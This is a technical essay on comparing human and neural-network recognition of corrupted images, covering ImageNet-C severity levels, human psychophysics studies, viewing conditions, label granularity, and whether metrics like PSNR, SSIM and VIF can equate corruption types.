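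This method keeps people from recognizing a blurred photograph just because they have already seen it sharp, and it saves a great deal of time. But it also counts a lucky guess as correct at every milder strength. A worker who picks one of the ten breeds at random each time has a 10% chance of being counted as correct at the strongest corruption, but a 41% chance (1 - 0.9^5) at the mildest of the five. Because accuracy from guessing rises as the corruption gets weaker, a 50% point from this method can't be compared directly with one from the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues.

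In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), Dodge and Karam tested eight people in a controlled laboratory. The participants saw each picture for a tenth of a second and chose among eight easy categories, such as flamingo and elephant. They scored 99.3% on clean images and were still more accurate than every network at the strongest noise and blur. Dodge and Karam continued the comparison in a journal article, *Human and DNN Classification Performance on Images With Quality Distortions* (2019).

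### A single photograph can fall much faster than the average

All these curves average over many photographs, so they fall more gradually than recognition of a single photograph does. Suppose each photograph in an experiment becomes unrecognizable abruptly, half of them at a noise width of 0.2 and the other half at 0.5. Accuracy then stays near 50% between those two widths.

Photographs do seem to differ in how recognizable they remain when corrupted. Dodge and Karam show some corrupted images of dogs that at least 90% of their workers named correctly and others that at least 90% got wrong. An average accuracy of 50% on a benchmark could therefore mean that nearly everyone recognizes many of the images and almost no one recognizes many others, rather than that about half of people recognize each image.

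A 2016 experiment by Ullman, Assif, Fetaya and Harari suggests that human recognition of a single picture can fall abruptly. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) reports that they cropped a photograph or lowered its resolution in small steps until more than half the participants failed to identify the object. At that last step, the share of participants who answered correctly fell by 71 percentage points on average, compared with 14 points for the computer vision programs of the time.

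The 71-point drop partly reflects how the researchers chose their examples, since they were looking for the step at which human recognition failed. *Five Points* also describes a later study in which a machine chose the examples. In that study, recognition dropped more for the machine and only slightly for people. Human recognition of a single picture can therefore collapse over a tiny change, but the 71-point drop does not establish that this is typical of noise or fog.

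### People lose more to blur, networks to noise

Dodge and Karam found that human accuracy fell faster for blur than for noise, while the networks' accuracy fell faster for noise. The human result depends on which strengths they picked. A blur of 6 pixels and noise of 120 are both third on their lists, but nothing else makes them equivalent, and with a gentler range of blur, human accuracy might have fallen faster for noise.

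The difference between people and networks is more robust, because both saw the same images. At the same steps, people had more trouble with blur and networks with noise, and relabelling the steps can't remove that disagreement. For example, making level 3 blur and level 3 noise equally hard for people would require stronger noise or weaker blur. Either change would widen the gap for those networks, which already found the noise harder. A severity scale that makes the two corruptions equally hard for people therefore can't do the same for those networks.

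Part of the explanation is that networks trained on sharp photographs rely heavily on fine detail, which blur removes and noise covers with false detail. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, showed networks striped patterns of different widths and found that ordinary networks responded most strongly to much finer stripes than networks trained partly on blurred images did. A viewer who relies on a dog's overall outline can ignore a good deal of speckle. This difference explains why networks have trouble with noise, but it explains less well why they have milder trouble with blur, which destroys the same fine detail.

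People also see blur all the time. Jang and Tong point out that vision is sharp only at the centre of gaze, and that objects nearer or farther than the point of focus look blurred. They suggest that this experience may help people recognize degraded objects in general.

### How the network curves have moved

In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) tested four networks on blur, noise, contrast and two kinds of compression. Blur and noise reduced the networks' accuracy the most. Experiments over the next two years showed that both impaired human recognition much less, so the images still held enough information to recognize the object.

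The early networks' noise curves resembled the human one but fell much sooner. Geirhos and colleagues looked for the noise width at which each network roughly matched a given human accuracy:

| Human accuracy to match | People | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45.6% | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 16.8% | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

At both accuracies, people tolerated about six times as much noise as AlexNet and a little over three times as much as VGG-16. So for noise alone, one could estimate the human curve fairly well by stretching AlexNet's.

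The same conversion from network difficulty to human difficulty fails for contrast. At 1% contrast, where people were guessing, VGG-16 still got 17.5% of the lossless images right. The network needed noise to be three times weaker than people did, but it recognized the lowest-contrast images better than they did, so the conversion has to be worked out separately for each corruption type.

People who could not make out the object spread their guesses fairly evenly over the 16 categories, while the networks mostly repeated one answer. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of the pictures and GoogLeNet did so for 86%. A network's score near the bottom of its curve therefore depends on how often its most common answer is correct.

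In the 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks from scratch on corrupted images, and each far outperformed people on the corruption type it had trained on. The improvement hardly carried over to unfamiliar noise. A network trained on eight other corruption types but not on uniform noise scored only 11 to 14% on uniform noise. The same was true of salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to a person.

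Training on blur seems to transfer better. Jang and Tong trained eight kinds of network on a mixture of clear and blurred images. The stronger version used blur with standard deviations of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels in equal shares. When they tested the networks on ImageNet-C, including its four extra corruption types, blur training had made them more robust to most of the corruptions. They did not measure human accuracy on those images, so the result covers only how network accuracy falls from level 1 to level 5. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) likewise found that mixed training made networks respond to blur more as people do, but that it only slightly reduced the networks' preference for surface texture over shape.

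*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) collected 85,120 new human trials from 90 observers and compared them with 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. Twelve of these sets contained corruptions at graded strengths, adapted from the 2018 study. The best models now matched or exceeded people on most of the sets, although people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. More training images helped more than any change in design. The most successful models were trained on between 14 million and 940 million images, compared with about one million for the standard ones.

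Some other methods did not help. Adversarial training, which prepares a network for tiny changes designed to fool it, made networks more vulnerable to ordinary corruptions, and stronger training made them worse.

The human curve is a fairly stable reference, but a network's curve depends on which network is tested and how it was trained. ImageNet-C's scoring formula relies on AlexNet, which had the lowest accuracy on noisy images of the three networks in the 2017 experiment.

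### Corruption types without a human curve

These experiments cover only a small part of ImageNet-C. Noise, blur and contrast have close counterparts in the benchmark, and eidolons have loose ones. The 2018 study also tested corruptions that ImageNet-C lacks, including inverted colours, rotation and scrambling of the image's frequency components. The experiments did not separately test fog, snow, frost, brightness, pixelation, JPEG compression, motion blur or zoom blur.

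Even impulse noise lacks human data. Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested networks on salt-and-pepper noise, which is very similar, but did not test people on it. They expected people to do about as well on it as on uniform noise, based on informal comparisons, and this seems likely.

Comparing human curves is also risky within the 2018 study. The noise, contrast and eidolon experiments were in the first batch, and blur was in the second. Between batches, the researchers made the mask that followed each picture four times stronger, reduced the pictures from 256 to 224 pixels, and used different observers. These changes, rather than the corruptions, could explain some of the difference between the noise and blur curves.

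In earlier experiments, each person saw a different random selection of images. The 2021 study removed this source of variation by showing the same images to several observers. It also used 224-pixel images throughout instead of a mixture of sizes. Its corruption strengths came from the 2018 experiments, not from ImageNet-C.

Most of the graded experiments also used grey photographs, while ImageNet-C's are in colour. In a test with three observers, Geirhos and colleagues found that removing colour from otherwise clean photographs lowered human accuracy by only 1.9 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Colour may help more when blur has erased the outlines, since a yellow patch on a branch could still suggest a bird.

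## How much do viewing time, image size and the list of answers move the threshold?

The best human curves for noise and contrast come from one kind of experiment, in which people see a small picture for a fifth of a second and pick one of 16 answers. Changing any of these conditions would move the curves, and changes that help viewers would shift the recognition threshold toward stronger corruption. Some conditions probably also matter more for one corruption type than for another, which is a bigger problem when comparing types such as fog and pixelation.

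### Viewing time

Geirhos and colleagues kept the display short to make the comparison with networks fairer. The networks they tested process an image in a single pass from input to answer, while the brain also sends signals back from later stages of processing to earlier ones and can keep working on a picture for as long as it stays in view. To limit this feedback, the researchers showed each picture for 200 milliseconds and then covered it with a noise mask for another 200. They claim only that this reduces feedback as far as an experiment of this kind can, and they cite a critical assessment of the argument.

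Viewing times vary across other studies. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) kept the 200 milliseconds and the mask. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) allowed 2.5 seconds. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) set no limit, and participants took a median of 26 seconds per image and occasionally as long as 40 minutes.

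*How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of viewing time directly, but only on uncorrupted photographs. The researchers recruited 2,647 online workers and showed them 4,771 photographs from ImageNet and ObjectNet, a collection of pictures that people took of objects in their homes. Each photograph appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for 10 seconds, followed by a mask. The workers then had unlimited time to pick the object from a list of 50 household objects.

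The researchers define an image's minimum viewing time as the shortest display at which at least half of the viewers name the object. This is a threshold on time instead of corruption. It is noisy for any single image because only seven people saw each image at each duration. If every viewer has a 40% chance of recognizing an image, at least four out of seven will still recognize it 29% of the time.

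People recognized most of the photographs from a brief flash. The ones they needed longer to recognize tended to show unusual examples of the object, and some were badly lit, partly hidden or blurry. Accuracy on these hard images fell steeply when the display was short. But when Mayo and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory, people who had 10 seconds recognized nearly all the images, including the hardest.

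Corruption makes images harder to recognize, so a short display probably lowers people's accuracy more on corrupted photographs than on clean ones. If so, a threshold measured at 200 milliseconds falls at a weaker corruption than the same people could handle with more time to look. The size of this difference is unknown because Mayo and colleagues did not test corrupted images and Geirhos and colleagues did not vary the viewing time.

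Viewing time may well affect the threshold more for some corruptions than for others. People typically need about 250 milliseconds to start moving their eyes to a new point, so a 200-millisecond display allows only one look. Fog, snow and frost are patchy, and a viewer with several seconds can search for the gaps and piece together a toucan from its beak and tail. Lowering the contrast affects the whole picture evenly, leaving no gaps to find. Extra time would then raise the threshold more for fog than for contrast, and two conditions that are equally hard at 200 milliseconds would no longer be equally hard at 10 seconds. No amount of time helps once the corruption has removed the information altogether, as extreme pixelation does.

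### Size, distance and the screen

Vision scientists measure the size of a picture by the angle it takes up in the viewer's field of view. One degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. In the first experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, observers viewed pictures 3 degrees wide with their chins on a support 123 centimetres from the screen. Mayo and colleagues used pictures 8 degrees wide. Their online workers held a credit card against the screen to show the screen's size, then did a test involving the eye's blind spot to show how far away they were sitting.

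Pixelation shows most clearly why this matters. A coarsely pixelated portrait can look like a jumble of squares from close up and like a face from across the room. The sharp edges of the squares are false detail that makes the real outlines harder to see. From farther away, the eye can't resolve the squares, so their edges fade while the broad pattern of light and dark remains visible. Squinting until the picture blurs has much the same effect. Blurring a pixelated image can therefore make it easier to recognize, although the blur adds no information.

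Level 5 pixelation might be noticeably harder for people in one laboratory than in another, even with identical image files, because the apparent size of the blocks depends on picture size and viewing distance. A 224-pixel image at this level is 56 blocks across. On the monitor in the 2018 study, each block would be about a millimetre wide, or 2.8 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) at 123 centimetres. Normal eyesight resolves about one arcminute, so the blocks would remain visible until the viewer moved back to about 3.5 metres, though their edges would soften sooner. At Mayo and colleagues' picture size, each block would measure 8.6 arcminutes.

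Stepping back has no comparable effect on low contrast, because the picture stays faint at any distance. The effect on noise is hard to predict, because distance smooths away both the fine speckle and the fine detail in the object. None of the experiments described here varied the distance, so these differences are inferences from how the eye works.

Cropping also changes the object's effective size. Mayo and colleagues cropped each photograph around the object, while ImageNet-C leaves the object where it is. A bird 40 pixels wide is only 10 blocks wide at level 5 pixelation. It would be 56 blocks wide if an experimenter cropped and enlarged the photograph until the bird filled the frame before pixelating it.

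Recognition can also depend on the average brightness of the screen during a session, because people's eyes adapt to it and may find a much lighter or darker picture harder to recognize. Geirhos and colleagues left out about 5% of their otherwise usable photographs for this reason. ImageNet-C's brightness corruption produces pictures like these, so they might be harder to recognize in a session that mixes corruption types than in one where every picture is bright.

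### Laboratory observers and online crowds

Geirhos and colleagues chose a laboratory because online platforms give researchers too little control over display times, screens, viewing angles and attention. Shen and colleagues wanted to measure the average person's performance, and chose online workers because they could recruit many more of them. They had 7,718 participants after excluding people who failed the qualification tests and sanity checks.

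The comparison by Mayo and colleagues shows roughly how large those errors are. Twelve people in the laboratory judged 200 of the photographs that the online workers had seen. At 17 milliseconds they were right only about half as often as the online workers, probably because slow home monitors kept the picture visible for about twice as long as intended. At 10 seconds they were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the online workers, which the researchers attributed to fewer distractions. At the durations in between, the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

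The monitor problem should be minor in experiments that show each image for 200 milliseconds. An extra 17 milliseconds doubles the shortest flash but lengthens a 200-millisecond one by only about 8%.

Inattention is harder to dismiss, and its effect depends on the accuracy used to define the threshold. The invented psychometric function used earlier is a logistic curve with its midpoint at a corruption strength of 10 and a scale of 2. If viewers have 16 answers and the lapse rate rises from 2% to 10%, the strength at which accuracy falls to 75% drops from 7.8 to 7.0, while the strength at which it falls to 50% drops only from 10.2 to 9.8. Someone using crowd data would do better to set the threshold near the middle of the curve, or to fit the lapse rate as Wichmann and Hill recommend.

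A response deadline also produces errors unrelated to perception. Observers in the 2018 study had 1.5 seconds to click, and missing answers, which occurred in 1.91% of trials on average, counted as wrong.

### Practice, feedback and repeated pictures

Practice raises accuracy, which moves the threshold toward stronger corruption. In the 2018 study, observers practised for about 10 minutes and then judged between 1,120 and 1,280 pictures in most experiments. Shen and colleagues collected about 16 answers from each of their 7,718 participants, or about 120,000 in total. Laboratory observers therefore have much more time than online workers to get used to strange-looking pictures.

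Feedback can have a similar effect, depending on its form. Geirhos and colleagues showed observers their average score after each block of trials, which may keep people motivated but doesn't tell them what any one picture contained. Feedback after every picture would let them learn, for example, that a certain kind of smear is usually a bicycle. That would suit a study of what people can achieve with training, but not one of how well they do when they first see a corruption.

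Showing a viewer the same photograph more than once is a worse problem, because they may answer from memory. Shen and colleagues never showed anyone the same original photograph twice, corrupted or not. Mayo and colleagues had the same rule, and discarded some images after finding that workers had got around it.

### Sixteen answers against a thousand

Shankar and colleagues divide ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 590 of inanimate objects and 410 of living things, including 118 dog breeds. Human studies of corrupted images mostly use the 16 entry-level categories instead. One reason, according to Li and colleagues, is that tests with hundreds of classes cannot include enough people. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) calls it infeasible to ask untrained annotators to choose among all 1,000 classes.

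How well people label ImageNet photographs depends heavily on training. In an early test, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), people could name up to five classes for each photograph. One annotator practised on 100 images and then labeled 258, including a correct class for 227 of them (88%). GoogLeNet, one of the networks in the later experiments on noise and blur, scored 94% on the same photographs.

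Shankar and colleagues prepared much more thoroughly. Five of the researchers trained for about two months on a set of 3,000 images, with immediate feedback and special exercises on groups such as terriers, monkeys and insects. They wrote a 400-page guide to telling the classes apart and consulted a dog show judge with 20 years of experience. During the test, they could look at the guide and at 100 example photographs of every class. They then labeled 2,000 clean photographs, half from the ImageNet validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set that some of the same researchers had built by following the original procedure. Their accuracy on the validation half, in percent, was:

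| Photographs | Five people, lowest to highest | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91.9 to 97.2 | 95.5 |
| Without dogs | 94.2 to 98.7 | 96.0 |
| Inanimate objects only | 97.0 to 99.1 | 95.0 |

The sample had equal shares of every class, so we can work out the accuracy on dogs from the first two rows. It was about 75 to 86% for the five people and 92% for the network. These figures are rough, since they come from about 118 dog photographs, but they mean that people who had studied the breeds for weeks and had the guide open still got at least one in eight clean dog photographs wrong. In the full test, all five people missed the same ten photographs, and nine of those showed dogs.

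These scores are also more lenient than ImageNet-C's, which count only one label per photograph as correct. Shankar and colleagues counted any label that fits, and found that 18.2% of the validation images have more than one. A photograph of a desk, for example, may also show a laptop, a mouse and a mug. Networks scored a median of 8.9 points higher under this rule, and people would presumably score higher too. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) identifies a handful of pairs of classes that are essentially duplicates, so even a viewer who knew every class would make some errors under ImageNet-C's rule, because they could only guess between the two. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) deals with this by merging classes that overlap or contain one another.

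The difficulty depends on how similar the listed answers are as well as how many there are. Choosing among 50 dissimilar objects may well be easier than choosing between two breeds of terrier. Mayo and colleagues picked their 50 household objects to be as dissimilar as possible, and people in the laboratory scored nearly 100% when they had time.

### The blurred terrier

Suppose a photograph shows a Norfolk terrier about 110 pixels wide, with ears perhaps 10 pixels across. Its folded ears are the easiest way to tell it from a Norwich terrier, whose ears stand up. Level 4 defocus blur averages every pixel over a disc about 17 pixels wide, which smears the ears into the head but leaves the body, legs and muzzle roughly in place. A viewer could still tell the animal from a truck but could not be sure of its breed.

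If viewers guess evenly among the answers they cannot rule out, and make no slips, their expected accuracy depends on what they can still see:

| What the viewer can still make out | Accuracy with 16 categories | Accuracy with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| The folded ears | 100% | 100% |
| One of two terrier breeds | 100% | 50% |
| One of ten terrier breeds | 100% | 10% |
| A dog of some kind | 100% | 0.8% |
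| Some four-legged animal | 25% | Below 0.8% |

The 25% in the last row comes from the four such animals on the list of 16: dog, cat, bear and elephant.

In the middle three rows, people can still recognize the subject of the same blurred photograph as a dog, but not as a Norfolk terrier. Whether a label is preserved therefore depends on the list of labels as well as the image, and ImageNet-C uses the long list.

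Anyone who can recognize a Norfolk terrier also knows that it is a dog. Apart from lucky guesses, accuracy with 16 categories is therefore an upper limit on accuracy with 1,000 classes for the same photographs. If half of viewers can't tell that a set of pictures shows dogs, at least half would fail to name the breeds. Viewers may also be unable to name the breeds even when nearly all of them recognize the dogs.

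The gap should be much smaller for objects that have only one ImageNet class or a few distinct ones. Its average size is hard to estimate, partly because the 16 categories cover only about a fifth of ImageNet's training images.

### Correcting for guesses

Researchers can correct for the fact that a short list makes guessing easier. They solve Wichmann and Hill's formula for F, the share of trials in which the viewer really recognizes the object. If p is the observed accuracy, g is the guess rate and lapses are negligible, this gives

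F = (p - g)/(1 - g)

An observed accuracy of 50% then corresponds to the following shares of recognition:

| Answers on the list | Guess rate | Share recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 44% |
| 16 | 6.25% | 47% |
| 50 | 2% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |

The correction is small for all these lists, but it can't turn a 16-way result into a 1,000-way result. The formula assumes that a viewer either knows the answer or knows nothing, whereas someone looking at the blurred terrier knows that it's a dog but not which kind. Recognizing a dog and recognizing its breed are separate tasks, each with its own F.

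In an invented example, recognition of "dog" follows a logistic curve with its midpoint at a blur of 10 and a scale of 2, and recognition of the breed follows one with its midpoint at 4 and a scale of 1. At a blur of 7, people recognize the dog 82% of the time. With 16 answers they score 83%, and correcting for guessing recovers the 82%. From this, the formula predicts 82% accuracy with 1,000 answers, but viewers recognize the breed in only 5% of trials, and guessing among the 118 breeds adds less than one percentage point.

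The correction changes the height of the curve at each corruption strength. The two tasks differ mainly in how much blur people can tolerate, and the 16-way answers contain no information about that difference. Finding the breed threshold requires testing people on breeds, which they would have to learn first.

### The dispute over fair comparison

These choices are part of a wider argument about how to compare people with machines. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does under particular conditions. For example, infants drop their toys as if unaware of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know that things fall and to lack only the motor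 control to act on that knowledge.

Firestone argues that differences in behaviour between people and machines may come from superficial constraints. People see sharply only at the centre of gaze, while a network may receive the whole image equally sharp. Networks often have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can usually name things more freely. He recommends giving machines human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits, and adapting the task to each. The 200-millisecond display is a machine-like limit on people, and the 16 categories adapt the task to how people name things.

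*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* supports this with the experiments on cropped photographs described earlier. People's sudden loss of recognition no longer distinguished them from machines once the researchers made the conditions more equal.

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that researchers examine a machine's score carefully but seldom ask how its human counterpart was chosen and scored, so they may be comparing the machine with an inflated idea of human ability. This objection applies to Hendrycks and Dietterich's conclusion that classifiers are subhuman, because the results on dog breeds suggest that most people would do badly at the 1,000-way task even on clean photographs.

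Some differences between people and networks remain in a fairer test, though, as Firestone expects. Shankar and colleagues gave both the same photographs and classes, and accepted every label that fitted. All five people were about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on the original validation set, while every network lost at least 5 percentage points. The list of answers is unlikely to explain this difference, because people and networks used the same one.

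Fair viewing conditions depend on what is being tested. A brief display is a defensible, if imperfect, way to compare people with a network that makes a single pass through an image. Label preservation only requires that a person can tell what the picture shows, so viewers should be free to take their time and step back from the screen. A photograph that people recognize in 200 milliseconds clearly keeps its label at the level of detail they were asked about, but one they fail to recognize that quickly may still be recognizable with a longer look.

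## Can an image quality metric put fog, noise, blur and pixelation on one scale?

No common image quality metric is known to track human difficulty equally well for every corruption type. A metric that did would show whether level 3 fog is as hard for people as level 3 pixelation, without human testing. The common metrics disagree with one another about fog, noise and blur, but they can still support narrower comparisons, such as whether two versions of motion blur are about equally strong.

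### What the metrics compute

The simplest metric is PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio that Becker and colleagues used. Take the difference between the original and the corrupted image at every pixel and colour, square it, and average the squares to get the mean squared error (MSE). With colour values from 0 to 1,

PSNR = -10 × log10(MSE)

PSNR is measured in decibels, and higher means closer to the original. For Gaussian noise without clipping, the MSE is the noise variance, so PSNR is -20 × log10(standard deviation). This gives 21.9 dB for ImageNet-C's level 1 noise (0.08) and 8.4 dB for its level 5 noise (0.38). Becker and colleagues measured 22.3 and 10.6 dB on real photographs. Clipping probably explains most of the gap at level 5, since it reduces a colour value of 1.3, for example, to 1.

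PSNR depends only on the size of the errors, not on whether they form a pattern. Adding 0.18 to every value in a dark photograph gives 14.9 dB, the same as level 3 noise, although it only makes the photograph look brighter.

PSNR barely distinguishes level 5 contrast from a blank image. Suppose a photograph's colour values have a standard deviation of 0.25. Level 5 contrast removes 95% of each value's difference from the average, which gives a PSNR of 12.5 dB. Removing the last 5% leaves a blank rectangle, with a PSNR of 12.0 dB. By this measure, the blank rectangle is closer to the original than an image with level 5 noise is, although, judging by the human noise data, people could probably still name more than half the objects at that noise level.

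SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small patches. As Zhang, Mou and Zhang (2011) explain, it rests on the idea that a change in image structure approximates the degradation people perceive. For a patch x of the original and the same patch y of the corrupted image,

SSIM = [(2·mx·my + C1)(2·cxy + C2)] / [(mx² + my² + C1)(vx + vy + C2)]

Here mx and my are the average brightnesses of the two patches, vx and vy are their variances, and cxy is their covariance, which is high when the patches get lighter and darker in the same places. C1 and C2 are small constants that prevent division by zero, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 when brightness runs from 0 to 1. The image's score is the average over all patches, and identical images score 1.

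SSIM reacts very differently to noise and to lost contrast in smooth areas. Here are the scores for two invented grey patches at ImageNet-C's level 3, assuming that the average brightness of each patch stays the same and nothing clips:

| Part of the image | Level 3 contrast | Level 3 Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Dog's fur, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Sky, standard deviation 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
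| Whole image, half fur and half sky | 0.62 | 0.22 |

The two corruptions get similar scores on the dog but very different scores on the whole image, because noise adds false structure to the empty sky. The sky matters little to a viewer trying to name the dog.

Multi-scale SSIM repeats the comparison on smaller and smaller copies of the image, usually five sizes, and multiplies the results using fixed weights. This captures both fine texture and broad shapes. It still compares corresponding positions, so an image can score badly if an object in it has moved slightly.

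Visual Information Fidelity, or VIF, estimates how much of the information in the original reaches the viewer. It works in four steps:

1. Split both images into bands of coarse and fine detail.
2. In each small region of each band, describe the corruption as fading, by a factor g, plus added noise of variance v.
3. Add a little more noise, of variance n, to represent the limits of human vision.
4. Divide the information that survives in the corrupted image by the information available in the original.

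If s is the variance of the original detail in a region, the ratio is

VIF = [sum of log(1 + g²s/(v + n))] / [sum of log(1 + s/n)]

In a single region with s = 1 and n = 0.1, fading to half strength (g = 0.5, v = 0) gives a VIF of 0.52, and so does adding noise of variance 0.3 without fading (g = 1). VIF can therefore put different corruptions on one scale, but it counts information about the whole picture, whether or not that information helps anyone recognize the object. Hu and colleagues based their scale of visual change on VIF. VIF can exceed 1 when an edit increases contrast, so they set visual change to 0 in such cases.

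LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs two pictures through a neural network trained to classify images and records the network's internal responses at several stages. It rescales the responses at each position to a standard length, subtracts one picture's from the other's, squares the differences, and adds them up with weights fitted to human judgments. A larger total means the pictures are less similar.

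The usual version of LPIPS uses AlexNet's responses, and ImageNet-C's corruption error divides by AlexNet's errors. Agreement between LPIPS and AlexNet's error rates would be weaker evidence about people than it seems, because both come from much the same network.

### Setting severities with SSIM

Some later benchmarks used SSIM to choose their corruption strengths. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, made corruptions that account for how far objects are from the camera. Their fog, for example, gets denser with distance. They applied 14 corruption types to about 16,000 photographs at five levels.

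Kar and colleagues adjusted their first settings because they didn't match ImageNet-C's levels. For each corruption type with a direct counterpart in ImageNet-C, they matched the average SSIM at every level, so their level 3 motion blur has the same average SSIM as ImageNet-C's level 3 motion blur applied to the same photographs.

This is a sensible way to compare two kinds of motion blur, but it can't make motion blur comparable with noise. If ImageNet-C's level 3 noise has a much lower SSIM than its level 3 blur, the matched versions will have the same difference. For types without a counterpart, Kar and colleagues increased the strength from level to level and only kept SSIM in a similar range to the others.

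Two fogs with the same average SSIM may still hide an object to different degrees. In the standard fog formula that Kar and colleagues use, the share of light that gets through is exp(-βd), where d is distance and β is the thickness of the fog. With β = 0.2 per metre, 67% of the light from a chair 2 metres away gets through, but only 20% of the light from a wall at 8 metres. A fog spread evenly across the image, with the same average SSIM, would probably hide the chair more and the wall less.

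Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) also tried to balance strength across corruption types in *RobustSpring*, a benchmark for programs that estimate motion and depth from video. It has 20 corruption types at one strength each. They tuned most types to an SSIM of about 0.7 but the four kinds of noise to about 0.2, because SSIM is less sensitive to blur than to noise and they wanted the artifacts to look similarly strong.

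The final SSIM values are 0.20 to 0.22 for noise and 0.70 to 0.75 for the other types. SSIM is not a common scale for these corruptions, because a single target was not enough and the researchers had to correct the metric by eye. The fur and sky example suggests one reason why.

Three of their settings apply to individual colour values, so they are easy to place on ImageNet-C's scale:

| Corruption | RobustSpring setting | Nearest ImageNet-C level |
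|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation 0.115 | 2 |
| Contrast | 16% kept | Between 3 and 4 |
| Brightness | 0.39 added | 4 |

If Oei and colleagues judged visual strength well, level 2 noise looks about as strong as level 4 brightness. The comparison is loose because their images are frames from a computer-rendered film at much higher resolution, where fine noise may be less noticeable.

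Oei and colleagues checked their targets with a small user study on contrast, fog, Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise and pixelation. Each page showed a clean frame and three versions of it with the same corruption, at SSIM values of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2. Participants picked the one that looked most "reasonably" corrupted, meaning clearly degraded but still recognizably close to the original. Of the 140 answers, from 14 sessions of ten choices each, 87% matched the target, compared with 33% expected by chance.

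The study supports the targets only coarsely, because the three options were so far apart that the middle one would often be the natural pick. A target of 0.5 might have done equally well. Agreement for noise could also be much worse than the average, and noise matters most here because it had the unusual target. If the choices were split evenly across the five types, 28 involved noise. If all 18 mismatches were among those 28, agreement for noise would be only 36%, barely better than chance.

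Participants also never compared one corruption type with another. They chose among strengths of fog or among strengths of pixelation, so there is no direct evidence that the fog and pixelation they chose looked equally strong to them. They weren't asked to name any objects either.

### How image-quality databases set five levels

Researchers test metrics on databases of degraded pictures that people have rated. Two of the best known, TID2013 and KADID-10k, also use five levels per corruption type, but the levels were set differently.

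*Image database TID2013* (Ponomarenko, Jin and colleagues, 2015) describes the first, which contains 3,000 images made from 25 originals with 24 corruption types at five levels. Volunteers in five countries rated the images in 985 sessions. The levels are usually described as targeting PSNR values of about 33, 30, 27, 24 and 21 dB. If so, images at the same level have roughly the same pixel error for most corruption types, but not necessarily the same visible degradation.

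*Tampere Image Database 2013 TID2013, version 1.0*, the database's documentation, gives a Spearman correlation of 0.69 between PSNR and the average human rating. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, with 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation. PSNR is thus a fair guide to quality on these pictures, but it misranks many of them.

KADID-10k contains 10,125 images, made by applying 25 types of corruption at five levels each to 81 originals. According to *DistortBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models can identify types of image degradation, Lin and colleagues adjusted the settings for each level by hand so that visible quality fell in roughly even steps, then collected 30 online ratings for each image.

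Ratings like these are the most direct evidence on whether two corruptions look equally bad. A researcher could pick a blur and a noise with the same average rating, even if their level numbers differ. This would match their visible quality, but it works only for corruption types in the databases, and neither database includes fog.

*DistortBench* also lists KADID-10k's settings, and some of them can be compared with ImageNet-C's:

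| Setting | ImageNet-C, levels 1 to 5 | KADID-10k, levels 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality | 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 | 43, 36, 24, 7, 4 |
| Radius of blur disc, pixels | 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Noise, standard deviation | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 | 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10 |

In the KADID-10k noise row, the listed numbers, 0.001 to 0.01, are assumed to be variances, as is usual for this kind of setting. If they are standard deviations, KADID-10k's noise is even milder.

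On KADID-10k's scale, ImageNet-C's level 3 JPEG compression falls between levels 3 and 4, its level 3 blur at level 4, and its level 3 noise well past level 5. Even ImageNet-C's mildest noise ranks higher than its strongest JPEG compression, which has the same quality setting as KADID-10k's level 4.

This strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that ImageNet-C's levels are not matched for visible quality. Lin and colleagues made the steps even within each corruption type, which doesn't guarantee that level 4 looks equally bad for JPEG and noise. The two collections also use pictures of different sizes, which matters for blur and compression.

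From level 2 onward, ImageNet-C's noise is stronger than any in TID2013 or KADID-10k. At 21 dB, TID2013's strongest noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.09, and KADID-10k's strongest is about 0.10. A metric may therefore agree with people on these databases and still be unreliable on ImageNet-C's level 5 noise, which is about four times as strong as any noise people rated in them.

Metrics agree imperfectly with human ratings even within the tested range. *A comprehensive evaluation of full-reference image quality assessment algorithms on KADID-10k* (2019) tried 29 metrics that compare an image with its original. None correlated above 0.9 with the human ratings, and for nearly every metric the correlation varied widely between corruption types.

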